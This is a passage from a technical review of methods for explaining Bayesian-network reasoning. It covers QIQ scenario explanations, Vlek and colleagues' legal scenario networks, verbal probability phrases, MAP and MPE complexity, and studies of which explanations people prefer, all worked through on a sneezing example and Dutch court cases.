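| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.91 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

The program uses a fixed scale to put strengths into words. On that scale, the first row means that diarrhoea becomes moderately less likely through infection and weakly more likely through gut upset. In the second row, it becomes weakly less likely through infection and moderately more likely through gut upset. Of all the methods here, this one explains the conflict most clearly, because readers learn the direction and rough size of each path's effect and can see which one prevails.

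When two causes share an effect, the program can also phrase a step as a contrast. In the lung network, for example, it can say that a lung disease usually points to cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes this conclusion more certain. The reader then learns what the evidence would have suggested without the second fact. With Henrion and Druzdzel's traces, readers have to work this out.

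The factors are only approximate. Sevilla and colleagues call the formula for a step "purely heuristic". They tested it on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with 200 random questions for each, by adding up the arguments and comparing the resulting probabilities with those from a standard algorithm. The average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across the networks, and the arguments tended to be too strong. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the method was much better at ordering cases than at estimating their probabilities. The standard algorithm is itself approximate when a network has several paths between variables, so these figures do not measure the error against exact probabilities.

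Sevilla's earlier test included a useful comparison, with a method that ignores the evidence and always answers with the prior probability:

| Error in the probability | Lung network, arguments | Lung network, prior only | ALARM, arguments | ALARM, prior only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Exceeded in 5% of questions | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

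ALARM is a 37-variable network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The arguments prevent many of the very large errors, but one question in twenty still has an error of more than 0.28 in the lung network and more than 0.37 in ALARM. Measured in log odds, the arguments barely reduced the mean error on ALARM, from 2.06 to 2.01. The number of possible arguments grows so fast that Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables.

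Harry's case shows where some of the error comes from. Sneezing should multiply the odds of a cold by 12.6 and raise its probability to 0.52, but Sevilla's formula gives a factor of 2.1 and a probability of 0.15. The formula uses only the table for sneezing, so it treats an allergy as having a probability of 0.5, when its prior probability is 0.08. The paw marks and the barking then change the factor so little that the program would treat all three findings as independent at a threshold of 0.5 in log odds, which Sevilla uses in several examples. Since neither the paw marks nor the barking has any effect on its own, the explanation would attribute everything to the sneezing. The threshold would have to be about 0.1 for the program to combine the three findings into one argument.

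## Scenario-based explanations

Following evidence along paths becomes awkward when findings matter only in combination, as the paw marks and the barking do. A scenario gives every relevant variable a value at once. The dog, the marks and the cat all appear in one story with one probability, so nobody has to decide how much each finding contributed to the result. Henrion and Druzdzel point out that scenarios also work in multiply connected networks, which their first method of tracing signs could not handle.

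Their prototype, QIQ, produces such an explanation when the user types "why" and the name of a variable. They print two outputs for Harry's cold, one after the sneezing alone and one after all three findings.

### From the network to a list of stories

QIQ first removes the variables that cannot affect the answer. Until Harry sees the paw marks, the dog is irrelevant to the cold, so QIQ removes the dog, the paw marks and the barking, leaving the cold, the cat and the allergy.

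The possible combinations of these variables form the branches of a tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. Two of the eight combinations contain an allergy without a cat, which the network makes impossible, and two contain neither a cold nor an allergy, which the sneezing rules out. Four scenarios remain. The factors below are for cold, cat, allergy and sneezing, in that order:

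| Scenario | Factors | Product | Probability given sneezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 0.08 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.0648 | 0.47 |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.99 | 0.0063 | 0.05 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.0662 | 0.48 |

The products add up to 0.1388, the probability of sneezing, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

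QIQ then sorts the scenarios by whether they are compatible or incompatible with a cold. It lists the most probable ones in each group and combines the rest as "other less probable scenario(s)". The compatible group contains scenario A, a cold with no cat and hence no allergy, with probability 0.47, and the other scenarios, with a combined probability of 0.06. The incompatible group contains only scenario B, in which a cat causes an allergy, with probability 0.48. Before rounding, the compatible group adds up to 0.52. The most probable scenario does not include a cold, although a cold is more likely than not, so a user needs the totals as well as the scenarios.

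The last part of the output compares A with B. Henrion and Druzdzel assume that people can judge two scenarios more easily by their differences than by their absolute probabilities, so QIQ mentions only events whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1.2. It lists the contrasts that favour the more probable scenario after "because" and those that favour the other after "although". In this example, it states that A is about as likely as B. Having a cold is a great deal less likely than not having one (0.08 against 0.92), although the absence of a cat is a great deal more likely than its presence (0.9 against 0.1). The output ends by giving a cold as "slightly more likely than not (p=0.52)".

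### Adding the paw marks and the barking

With all three findings entered, the dog becomes relevant, and the barking makes it certain. QIQ now prints:

| Group | Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with a cold | A. Cold, no cat, no allergy, dog | 0.38 |
| | B. Cold, cat, allergy, dog | 0.05 |
| | Other less probable scenarios | 0.01 |
| Incompatible with a cold | C. No cold, cat, allergy, dog | 0.56 |

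The total for a cold is 0.44. The program compares A with B and with C, and concludes that a cold is "fairly unlikely".

Henrion and Druzdzel describe the cut-off for listing a scenario in two ways. One is that QIQ groups the least probable scenarios as long as they together contribute less than 15 per cent of their list's probability. The other is that it separately lists each scenario that contributes more than 10 per cent. Only the 10 per cent rule fits both outputs. In the second output, QIQ lists scenario B, which has about 12 per cent of the probability of a cold. The 15 per cent rule would have grouped B with the remaining scenarios, because together they have just under 15 per cent. Users can change the cut-off, so the two outputs may come from different settings.

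The comparisons don't quite follow their own rule either. QIQ explains why A is less likely than C with the same two contrasts, cold and cat, that it used after the sneezing to explain why two scenarios were about equally likely. The full calculation after the sneezing is

P(A) / P(B) = (0.08 / 0.92) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 0.8) = 0.98

The last factor arises because a cat causes an allergy only 80 per cent of the time, whereas without a cat there is certainly no allergy. The output omits this factor, although its contrast of 1.25 is above the threshold of 1.2. Without the factor, the ratio would be 0.78, and A would no longer look about as likely as B.

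The paw marks add another factor, because even with a dog they are about 1.4 times as probable if there is also a cat. This lowers the ratio from 0.98 to about 0.7. This factor is the only thing that changed between the two comparisons and is well above the threshold, yet QIQ omits it. A reader who compares the two outputs will see the same reasons given for different results. To fix this, the program only has to include the probabilities of the findings among the contrasts.

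### Deciding what belongs in a story

Dropping irrelevant variables shortens an explanation and keeps the comparison between scenarios fair. Suppose QIQ had kept the dog, the marks and the barking after the first sneeze. Scenario A would have split into six versions, the most probable of which, with no dog, no marks and no barking, has a probability of 0.38. The most probable version of scenario B would have a probability of only 0.24, because a cat may or may not leave marks, which divides B's probability more evenly. The best story with a cold would then seem much more probable than the best story without one, although nothing about Harry's case had changed.

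Lacave and Díez describe a proposal by Shimony to prune scenarios further by leaving out any fact that changes the probability of the evidence by no more than a chosen amount. If Harry has a cold, the probability of sneezing is 0.99 with an allergy, 0.90 without one and 0.91 on average. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program can leave out the allergy and give the scenario as "Harry has a cold". The probability of this scenario is 0.52, the total for the three scenarios that include a cold.

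Gámez suggested mentioning only unusual values, so that a medical program would omit the fact that a patient does not have meningitis. This suits readers who take the normal state for granted. In Harry's case, though, it would remove "no cat" from scenario A, and the absence of a cat is the main reason that scenario is as probable as it is. Gámez found that criteria based on relevance and independence gave better results when the usual value was hard to identify.

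Henrion and Druzdzel also suggested two ideas that QIQ did not yet use. One was to merge linked variables, so that the cat could cause sneezing directly, with a strength of 0.72, and the scenarios would no longer mention the allergy. The other was to select scenarios by their consequences as well as their probability, since a doctor may need to hear about an unlikely scenario in which the patient dies. This would make the explanation more useful for decisions, but the listed scenarios would no longer be the ones that account for most of the probability.

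### Telling it as a story

The experiments on jurors suggest that people follow events more easily when they are presented in causal order. QIQ can therefore put causes before effects and join them with causal words, as in "cat causes allergy, which causes sneezing". "Hence" introduces what follows from the absence of a cause, as in "no cat, hence no allergy".

The program puts "but" before an event that is improbable given what came before it in the story. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example "cat, but no allergy, hence no sneezing", where "but" is used because a cat fails to cause an allergy only one time in five. In a long story, the word could also mark an improbable step that a reader following the plot might miss. Because the program judges each event only by its probability given its causes, a story made up of many moderately likely events can be very improbable without containing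 a single "but".

### How likely is "fairly unlikely"?

QIQ's wording can change how an explanation comes across. When the probability of a cold falls from 0.52 to 0.44, the description changes from "slightly more likely than not" to "fairly unlikely", which sounds like a bigger drop than eight percentage points. The printed examples also describe a probability of 0.1 as "unlikely" for the cat but "very unlikely" for unknown causes of paw marks.

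Translating probabilities into phrases requires setting boundaries between the phrases. An earlier scheme by Christopher Elsaesser, which Lacave and Díez describe, used "highly improbable" for 0.01 to 0.08 and "improbable" for 0.09 to 0.18. Before any evidence, Harry's cold would fall just below the boundary between the two and the cat just above it.

Studies by David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and others, summarised by Henrion and Druzdzel, found that people largely agree on how to rank phrases that express probability but differ considerably over the numbers they stand for. People also attach a wider range of numbers to a phrase when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves, so they seem to know that others may mean something different. An explanation in words alone therefore conveys the order of probabilities more reliably than their size.

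Translation makes this worse. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) reports an experiment in which speakers of five languages drew the proportions that such expressions brought to mind. The French, German, Mandarin and Arabic counterparts of "likely" and "probable" produced lower proportions than the English words, in some cases below one half. Only five expressions, including "almost certain" and "chances about even", showed no significant difference between any of the languages. A program that translated its phrases with a dictionary could therefore lead users to read a probable diagnosis as improbable.

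One remedy is to show words and numbers together, rather than treat the words as translations of the numbers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that does this for experts who supply a network's probabilities. Its designers placed the phrases near the numbers rather than directly beside them, so that the two would serve as independent anchors. QIQ similarly pairs phrases with numbers for readers, who may learn over time how the two correspond.

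Comparisons such as "much more likely" could depend on the difference between two probabilities, their ratio, or the ratio of their odds. Elsaesser and Henrion tested all three in *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (1990, put online in 2013). They sent questionnaires to 25 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and got usable answers from 19. Each question gave the probability of an unnamed event before and after new information. The staff chose among four phrases, from "a little" to "a great deal" more or less likely, and judged 747 pairs of probabilities in total.

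Differences in probability fitted the answers best. From a starting probability of 0.5, a change counted as "somewhat" more or less likely at about 8 percentage points, "quite a bit" at about 20 and "a great deal" at about 32. These thresholds were roughly the same for other starting probabilities, except the one for "a great deal less likely", which required a fall of about 50 points from 0.9 but about 24 from 0.3.

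These boundaries matched 72 per cent of the answers, whereas guessing would match 25 per cent. Elsaesser and Henrion had derived the boundaries from the same answers, so the match would probably be somewhat lower for other people. They also tested only changes in the probability of one event, but QIQ also uses the phrases to compare two scenarios.

The rule gives sensible results for Harry. The barking raises belief in the cold from 0.27 to 0.45, which counts as "somewhat more likely". But the rule can mislead when probabilities are small. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as only "a little more likely", though the risk is now ten times as high. Under Elsaesser's earlier scheme, which used ratios, it would count as "a great deal more likely". That phrase may be better for a patient whose chance of a fatal disease has risen tenfold, even if most people would not choose it for an unnamed event.

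### Networks built from stories

QIQ extracts stories from a finished network. Charlotte Vlek and colleagues instead built networks for criminal cases from the stories that a court has to compare. *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives* (2014) sets out the method, and *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios* (Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, 2016) adds a way to generate explanations. Vlek and colleagues were concerned that a judge or jury who could not understand a network would in effect hand the decision to the person who built it.

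In QIQ, a scenario is any assignment of values that fits the evidence. Vlek and colleagues object that this would include "Jane had no knife, Jane did not stab Mark, Mark died", which does little to explain Mark's death. Their scenarios consist of events that belong together, and they represent this connection with a fixed network pattern called the scenario idiom. The idiom has one variable for the whole scenario, with an arrow to each of its events. If the scenario is true, every event in it is true with probability 1.

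As a result, evidence for one event in a scenario also raises belief in the others. If a witness saw Jane with a knife, the scenario becomes more probable, and so does the fight between Jane and Mark that is supposed to have led to the stabbing. Vlek and colleagues call this the transfer of evidential support. Other patterns represent a story within a story, allow small variations, and combine rival scenarios in one network so that at most one can be true. The modeller starts with a rough outline and replaces an event with a more detailed story only if there is, or could be, evidence about the details.

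To assess the quality of a scenario, they use three criteria from Pennington and Hastie's story model and express each in terms of the network:

- **Completeness.** A scenario must match a general scheme, with nothing missing and nothing left over. The scheme for a murder contains a motive, an opportunity, the killing and the death.
- **Consistency.** The events must be able to happen together. If Jane was supposedly at the cinema and at Mark's home at the same time, the network gives that combination, and so the whole scenario, a probability of 0.
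- **Plausibility.** The plausibility of an event is its probability before any evidence, and that of a connection is the probability of the second event given the first.

Only plausibility is a matter of degree. To make an event implausible, the modeller works backwards from its intended probability. Suppose a killing should have a prior probability of 0.01 and the scenario that contains it has 0.001. The killing is certain if the scenario is true, so its probability if the scenario is false must be

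(0.01 − 0.001) / 0.999 = 0.009

The explanation presents each scenario as a short text, with "then" between events that only follow one another and "therefore" between causes and effects. It also gives the scenario's probability before and after the evidence, and rates in words how strongly each finding supports or undermines the scenario. The rating is based on the ratio P(scenario | finding) / P(scenario). A ratio between 1 and 10 is weak support, up to 100 moderate, up to 1,000 strong, and anything higher very strong. The explanation also points out events and connections with a probability of 0.01 or less and notes whether any evidence supports them. If none does, the scenario has an evidential gap. In one scenario for Mark's death, he falls on the knife. No evidence makes such a fall likely, so the explanation would draw the jury's attention to it.

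### Three stories about a body

Vlek and colleagues tried the method on a real Dutch case, with the names changed. Bert had killed Chris, and the question was whether Adam had helped to move the body. A court convicted Adam, but the Court of Appeals found the evidence insufficient. Adam's DNA was on the body, and all three men had been involved in growing cannabis at the house where Adam often stayed. The DNA could have come from carrying the body or from a couch in the house. The Court of Appeals also considered another possible source, a blanket that Adam had slept under and that Bert might have used to wrap the body.

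The modellers turned the court's qualitative discussion into numbers. They gave the DNA match a probability of 0.99 if Adam carried the body, 0.9 if Bert used the blanket, and 0.1 if the DNA could have come only from the couch. With seven findings entered, the network gave:

| Scenario | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Bert moved the body | 0.001 | 0.53 | 530 |
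| Bert moved it alone | 0.001 | 0.12 | 118 |
| Bert moved it alone in the blanket | 0.001 | 0.29 | 291 |

These figures fit the acquittal, because a 0.53 probability that Adam helped is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the court had been able to rule out the blanket scenario, that probability would have risen to 0.53 / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.75. But Vlek and colleagues gave all three scenarios the same prior probability for lack of better information, and other priors would have changed the result.

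The verbal ratings are much less informative than the numbers. Each of the seven findings gets the same rating in all three scenarios, and the evidence as a whole is always rated "strong". The DNA match, for example, is rated as moderate support for Adam's guilt and for both scenarios in which he is innocent. This is correct, since each rating compares a scenario only with its own prior probability. But a juror would want to know that the match favours Adam's involvement over the couch scenario by about ten to one, and over the blanket scenario hardly at all. The explanation lists which findings distinguish between the scenarios, but not which scenario they favour.

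Vlek and colleagues compiled this explanation by hand, but they designed the format so that a program could produce it. This kind of explanation works only for networks built by their method, whereas QIQ can be applied to an existing causal network.

### What a story's probability means

The probability of a QIQ scenario is the probability that all its events happen. In Vlek and colleagues' networks, however, a scenario variable can be false even when all the scenario's events are true. Suppose a story has two everyday events, each with a probability of 0.5 and unconnected apart from the story. Both will happen by coincidence about a quarter of the time, yet the scenario variable may have a prior probability of 0.001. Readers who take 0.001 as the chance that both events happened will greatly underestimate that chance.

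This difference may also affect accuracy. In *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of building networks from scenarios, using a computer simulation in which they knew what had really happened. All the methods did well when the scenarios covered every possibility, but some gave probabilities that disagreed with the simulation when the scenarios were incomplete. Defining a scenario as the conjunction of its events worked well in both settings. Courts seldom have a complete list of possibilities. In the case about Adam, the three scenarios leave a 6 per cent probability that something else happened.

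A probable story also has to meet the legal definition of a crime. *Building a stronger case* (Van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds patterns for legal facts, with rules about which events count as each fact. The network can then show whether a story contains everything the law requires.

It is also debatable whether the quality of a story should appear separately from its probability. Günther and Friedrich, in *A Bayesian Justification for the Scenario Approach to Legal Proof* (2025), argue that the best scenario is simply the most probable one given the evidence. They measure how well a scenario explains the evidence by P(evidence | scenario) / P(evidence), and its coherence by the probability of all its events together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The posterior probability of a scenario is then

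explanation × coherence × product of the separate probabilities

This can be worked out for Harry's two main scenarios after the sneezing:

| Scenario | Explanation | Coherence | Product of separate probabilities | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 6.5 | 1.1 | 0.066 | 0.47 |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 6.5 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.48 |

The cat story is about nine times as coherent as the other story, because its cat and its allergy go together. But its events, taken separately, are about nine times less probable, so the two stories are almost equally probable overall. Coherence already counts towards the posterior probability, so a juror who sees 0.48 and then gives the cat story extra credit for its coherence would count that coherence twice. The same risk arises whenever an explanation shows a rating of a story's quality next to its probability.

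### Can courts use such networks?

In three Dutch criminal trials, one party submitted a Bayesian analysis of the whole case, and the court declined to use it each time. Hampson and van Leeuwen, in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases* (2025), describe the main objections. Many of the numbers rest on personal judgement, different experts may build different networks for the same case, and a precise result can seem more authoritative than it is.

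They then each modelled the same verdict, about the armed robbery of a supermarket, working separately and without knowing the case beforehand. One combined standard patterns for elements such as motive, opportunity and witness reliability, while the other built the network around a scenario. The first network had 24 variables and took 3.1 hours to build, and the second had 52 and took 9.5 hours. Only one person used each method, so the difference may reflect the people as much as the methods, but it shows that the same verdict can lead to very different networks.

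Adding probabilities also changed the structure. In the scenario network, 18 of the 52 variables differed between the versions with and without probabilities. Hampson and van Leeuwen had hoped that courts could use networks without probabilities to check their reasoning. Those networks revealed unstated assumptions and gaps in the verdict, but no probabilistic fallacies.

The scenario network in that study had separate layers for what happened and for what the defendant did. In *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence*, Di Bello (2026) uses a shooting in Connecticut to explain why this separation is hard to get right. A video showed someone getting out of a car near the victim's home, and two witnesses identified that person as the defendant. The video establishes what the person did but not who it was, and the witnesses' testimony means little without the video, so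 both are needed to place the defendant at the scene.

One could define "the defendant was near the scene" as "the person in the video was near the scene, and that person was the defendant". Di Bello objects that the defendant might have been nearby without appearing in the video. The definition would also let each piece of evidence raise the probability on its own. But the inference depends on substituting one name for another, and Di Bello concludes that it needs a richer formal language than ordinary Bayesian networks provide. A sentence such as "the defendant parked the car and walked to the building" is easy to read partly because it merges the question of what the person in the video did with the question of whether that person was the defendant. An explanation in story form can therefore hide the weaker of the two answers.

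Legal scholars also disagree about who should build the networks. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, examines Dutch case law to ask whether such models can guide judges, and argues that the court should lead the modelling rather than experts. Spaić (2026), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, replies that Mackor's criticisms of experts apply equally to judges. Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, builds on Mackor's proposal but replaces formal networks with a checklist of critical questions for judges. Hampson plans to refine this first version before testing it empirically.

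## How faithful a few stories are to the full calculation

A list of every scenario that fits the evidence gives the exact answer. No two scenarios overlap and together they cover every possibility, so the probability of a cold is the sum of the probabilities of the scenarios that include one. The answer is only approximate when a program shows a few scenarios and the reader estimates the probability of a cold from those.

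After Harry's first sneeze, the most probable scenario has no cold (0.48), yet a cold is more likely than not (0.52). Showing the most probable scenario with a cold beside the most probable one without doesn't correct this. A reader who weighs 0.47 for the cold against 0.48 for the cat gets a probability of 0.47 / 0.95 = 0.49 for a cold, which is still below one half.

Such an error can't exceed the total probability of the scenarios not shown. Let F be the total probability of the scenarios shown in favour of a hypothesis, A the total of those shown against it, and R the rest. The true probability of the hypothesis lies between F and F + R, and so does F / (F + A), the estimate of a reader who ignores the rest. For Harry's two scenarios R is only 0.06, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.52, so the two scenarios alone are not enough to determine which side is more probable.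 They would be enough only if F or A were above one half. This happens once Harry has also seen the paw marks and heard the barking, because the story without a cold then has a probability of 0.55 by itself.

R can be much larger. Suppose a patient's fever has a 0.40 probability of being caused by a virus and a 0.10 probability of being caused by each of six bacterial infections. The virus is the most probable story, but the total probability of a bacterial infection is 0.60. If the program shows only the most probable story from each side, the reader compares 0.40 with 0.10 and puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 0.20. In a more extreme case, one story against a hypothesis could have a probability of 0.02 while 98 stories for it have 0.01 each, so the most probable story alone gives almost no information about how probable the hypothesis is.

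Printing the total for each side above the list, as QIQ does, guards against this. A doctor who reads "bacterial infection 0.60, virus 0.40" should not assume that the side with the longest bar is more probable. But the totals require a full calculation. A program can rank stories just by multiplying entries from the tables, but to turn those products into probabilities it must divide by the probability of the evidence, which is a sum over all the stories.

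Totals give the reader the correct probability but don't necessarily explain it. After the sneeze, a cold is more likely than not only because Harry may have both a cold and an allergy, and QIQ lists that possibility among its "other less probable" scenarios. A better rule would be to add scenarios until the ones shown favour the same conclusion as the full calculation. Here, adding the scenario with the cold, the cat and the allergy would be enough, because it moves the reader's estimate for a cold from 0.49 to 0.52.

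### The best complete story and the best partial one

The most probable explanation (MPE) is the assignment h to all unobserved variables that maximizes P(h | e), where e is the evidence. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) assignment is the most probable assignment to only the variables the user wants explained, with the other unobserved variables summed out. *BayesL* calls this marginal MAP, and some older papers also use "MAP" for the MPE.

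The choice of variables can decide the answer. After the sneeze, the same network gives:

| Variables to explain | Most probable assignment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | cold | 0.52 |
| Cold, allergy | a tie between a cold alone and an allergy alone | 0.48 each |
| Cold, cat, allergy | no cold, cat, allergy | 0.48 |
| All six unobserved variables | cold, and none of the others | 0.38 |

Each added variable splits the existing stories into more specific ones and divides their probability among them. Adding the cat slightly lowers the probability of the story with the cold alone, because there may be a cat that has not set off an allergy. Adding the dog, the paw marks and the barking lowers the probability of the cat story more. QIQ avoids this distortion by dropping irrelevant variables. The best story therefore switches from a cold to no cold and back again as variables are added,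 though nothing about Harry has changed.

The three calculations also differ in difficulty. Computer scientists sort them by their worst cases:

| Task | What makes it hard | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | searching the complete stories | NP-hard |
| Probability of a hypothesis | adding up the complete stories | PP-complete |
| MAP | searching partial stories, each of which needs such a sum | NP^PP-complete |

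An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. A complete story is easy to check because its joint probability with the evidence is a single product. PP contains problems that depend on counting, such as whether more than half of all possible assignments make a logical formula true. MAP combines the two difficulties. *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for inference and MAP, which concern yes-or-no versions of these problems, such as whether a probability exceeds a threshold.

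Finding the best complete story is, in theory, easier than computing the probability it is meant to help explain. Finding the partial stories that readers would prefer is harder than either. Even approximating MAP is intractable in general, as Kwisthout notes in *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations*. Efficient exact methods typically need a network with low treewidth, meaning roughly that its structure is close to a tree.

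### Too many stories, each too detailed

With n unobserved two-valued variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, though the evidence may rule some of them out:

| Two-valued variables | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 37 | about 137 billion |
| 223 | about 10⁶⁷ |

The last row has as many variables as Andes, a tutoring network that Valero-Leal and colleagues used in their experiments.

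A large number of possible stories would not matter if a few of them held most of the probability. Henrion and Druzdzel believed that two to four often do, but they gave no figures. Irrelevant variables spread the probability over more stories. Suppose we add ten variables that have nothing to do with Harry's sneezing, each with one value that has a probability of 0.9. The probability of the most probable version of the cat story falls from 0.48 to 0.48 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.17. With thirty such variables, it falls to 0.02. The story still explains the sneezing just as well, but it is less probable because each added detail could be wrong, which is the arithmetic behind the conjunction fallacy.

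A program does not have to write out every story to find the best ones. Shimony (1991, online 2013), in *Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs*, describes a best-first search that works like this:

1. Start with the evidence and keep a list of unfinished stories.
2. Take the most promising story and extend it with each possible value of a neighbouring variable.
3. Score each new story by multiplying the table entries that are already fixed, and count the missing ones as 1.
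4. Stop when the story at the top of the list is complete.

Missing entries count as 1, so completing a story can never raise its score. The first complete story to reach the top is therefore the best, and continuing the search produces the next best, and so on. In a singly connected network, the search time grows only in proportion to the network's size, but in other networks it can grow exponentially.

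Shimony suggests stopping when a story's probability falls below some fraction of the first one's. This keeps the list short but doesn't limit the total probability of the stories it omits. For the patient with a fever, a cut-off of one third would end the search after the virus, since each bacterial infection is a quarter as probable.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

A complete story must assign a value to every variable, including those that have no bearing on the evidence. Shimony calls this the overspecification problem. The proposed remedy allows a story to leave a variable unassigned if its value could not affect the variables that the story assigns.

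Shimony's example is an effect with four possible causes. The effect has a probability of 0.9 if at least one cause is present and 0.1 if none is. Suppose we have observed the effect and know that the first cause is absent. The other three causes have eight combinations, but once one of them is present, the other two don't change the effect's probability. Four partial stories are therefore enough. Three of them each have one cause present and leave the other two open, and in the fourth all three are absent.

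Exact independence of this kind is rare, so Shimony also allows a tolerance δ, like the one that removed the allergy from the story of Harry's cold. With this tolerance, the method ignores a variable when the lowest probability is at least 1 − δ times the highest. The allergy drops out of the story when δ is 0.10 but stays when δ is 0.09. Neither value is obviously right, and readers can't tell from the story which one the program used.

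Leaving variables open also makes stories overlap. With δ at 0.10, "Harry has a cold" and "a cat gave Harry an allergy" each have a probability of 0.52. These add up to 1.05 because both stories include the cases in which Harry has a cold and an allergy. A reader can no longer check partial stories by adding up their probabilities, and may well think two overlapping stories are mutually exclusive.

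The problem returns when variables have many values, for instance when one variable lists every possible infection. *Relevant Explanations* (Shimony 1993, online 2013) therefore lets a story assign a set of values to a variable, such as "one of the six bacterial infections". If the six do not differ in ways that matter to the evidence, the patient's best story becomes a bacterial infection, with a probability of 0.60, and the most probable story agrees with the most probable side. Shimony acknowledges that slight changes to the probabilities can still change the explanation, and again suggests approximate independence as a remedy.

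### Probable stories and stories that explain

All these methods still choose the story with the highest posterior probability. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Chajewska and Halpern (1997, online 2013) compare this with an older philosophical idea, taken from Peter Gärdenfors, that an explanation is something the listener does not yet know that makes the event less surprising. They measure an explanation's power by P(event | explanation) / P(event), using the probabilities from before anyone knew that the event had happened. Günther and Friedrich later used the same ratio for scenarios. For Harry's cold and the sneezing, the ratio is 6.5.

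The ratio has faults too. As an explanation of Harry's sneezing, "Harry sneezed and a coin landed heads" gets the highest possible score because it makes the sneezing certain, yet it explains nothing. Adding an irrelevant fact to a good explanation doesn't lower the ratio, whereas it lowers the posterior probability. The ratio also doesn't depend on how probable the explanation is, so a rare disease scores as well as a common one that produces the same symptom equally often. Chajewska and Halpern propose combining features of both approaches with a causal requirement, since they hold that all explanations are causal.

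They also distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass explains why someone believes it rained last night, but it doesn't explain the rain. Scenarios mix the two. "A cat caused an allergy, which caused the sneezing" explains an event, but QIQ uses it to explain a degree of belief in a cold. A story can explain the event well and still explain the degree of belief badly.

A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In one of Gärdenfors's examples, a man who worked with asbestos has lung cancer. A friend who knows about his job needs to hear how often asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. A scenario alone supplies only facts like the man's job, which are the values of variables in a particular case.

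Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011, online 2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, rank partial stories by a different ratio, the generalised Bayes factor:

P(evidence | story) / P(evidence | not the story)

This is the weight of evidence before taking the logarithm. After the sneeze, the relevant scores are:

| Story | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Cold | 12.6 |
| Allergy | 12.6 |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 11.5 |
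| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 11.3 |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 7.4 |

The method picks the two single causes without including irrelevant detail or requiring a tolerance. But the ratio measures only how strongly the evidence favours a story, so a story with a prior probability of 0.001 and a ratio of 12.6 would still have a posterior probability of just over 0.01.

### Which explanations people prefer

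Researchers had mostly defended such measures by pointing to examples where the result agreed with their own intuitions. Pacer, Williams and colleagues, in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, asked other people. They compared four models:

- the most probable explanation;
- the most relevant explanation of Yuan and colleagues;
- the explanation tree, which adds whichever variable carries the most information about the remaining unknowns, and ranks the resulting stories by posterior probability;
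- the causal explanation tree, which adds variables by their causal influence on the event, and ranks stories by how far bringing them about would raise its probability.

The study took two small networks from earlier papers, which had used them to argue for different models. In one, a gene and a vaccine affect the chance of a disease. In the other, current flows through a circuit if gate A fails, or if gate B fails together with C or D. Participants read versions about alien diseases or lake ecology, which gave the probabilities as frequencies out of 1,000.

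In the first experiment, participants wrote down the single best explanation for an observed event. After excluding those who failed comprehension checks or did not finish properly, Pacer and colleagues analysed 109 of 188 people. In the gene network, 73 per cent gave the same answer, that the individual had the gene and had not received the vaccine. The network's own probabilities show how far this is from the most probable story:

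| Story | Probability given the disease | Probability of the disease given the story |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, vaccine | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| No gene, no vaccine | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Gene, no vaccine | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| No gene, vaccine | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Carriers of the gene usually get the vaccine, so most of those who fall ill have been vaccinated. People chose the combination that makes the disease most likely, even though that combination is less than half as probable as the leading story.

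In the circuit, 43 per cent of participants named B and C and 40 per cent named A. The two explanations are almost equally probable given the current, at 0.38 and 0.41. Pacer and colleagues were surprised that so many chose the pair, which is both less probable and more complex. Ranking by posterior probability does badly here because it places "Gate D is working", which has a probability of 0.71 given the current, above the failure of any single gate, even though D working does not explain the current.

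In the second experiment, 165 people rated ready-made explanations on a scale from very bad to very good. For each k, Pacer and colleagues counted how many explanations appeared in both the model's top k and a participant's top k, divided by the number of explanations, and added up the results. The table also gives what a ranking unrelated to people's would score on average, if we ignore ties:

| Model | Written, circuit (correlation) | Written, gene (correlation) | Rated, circuit (score) | Rated, gene (score) |
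|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
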